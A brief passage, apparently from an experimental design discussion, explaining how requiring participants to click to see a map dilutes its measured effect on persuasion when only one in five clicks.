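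Some people in the map groups should have to click a button to see the map, with no extra pay. If only one in five clicks, a map that halves persuasion among its readers would reduce persuasion across the group by about a tenth, even if those who click are as easy to persuade as everyone else.
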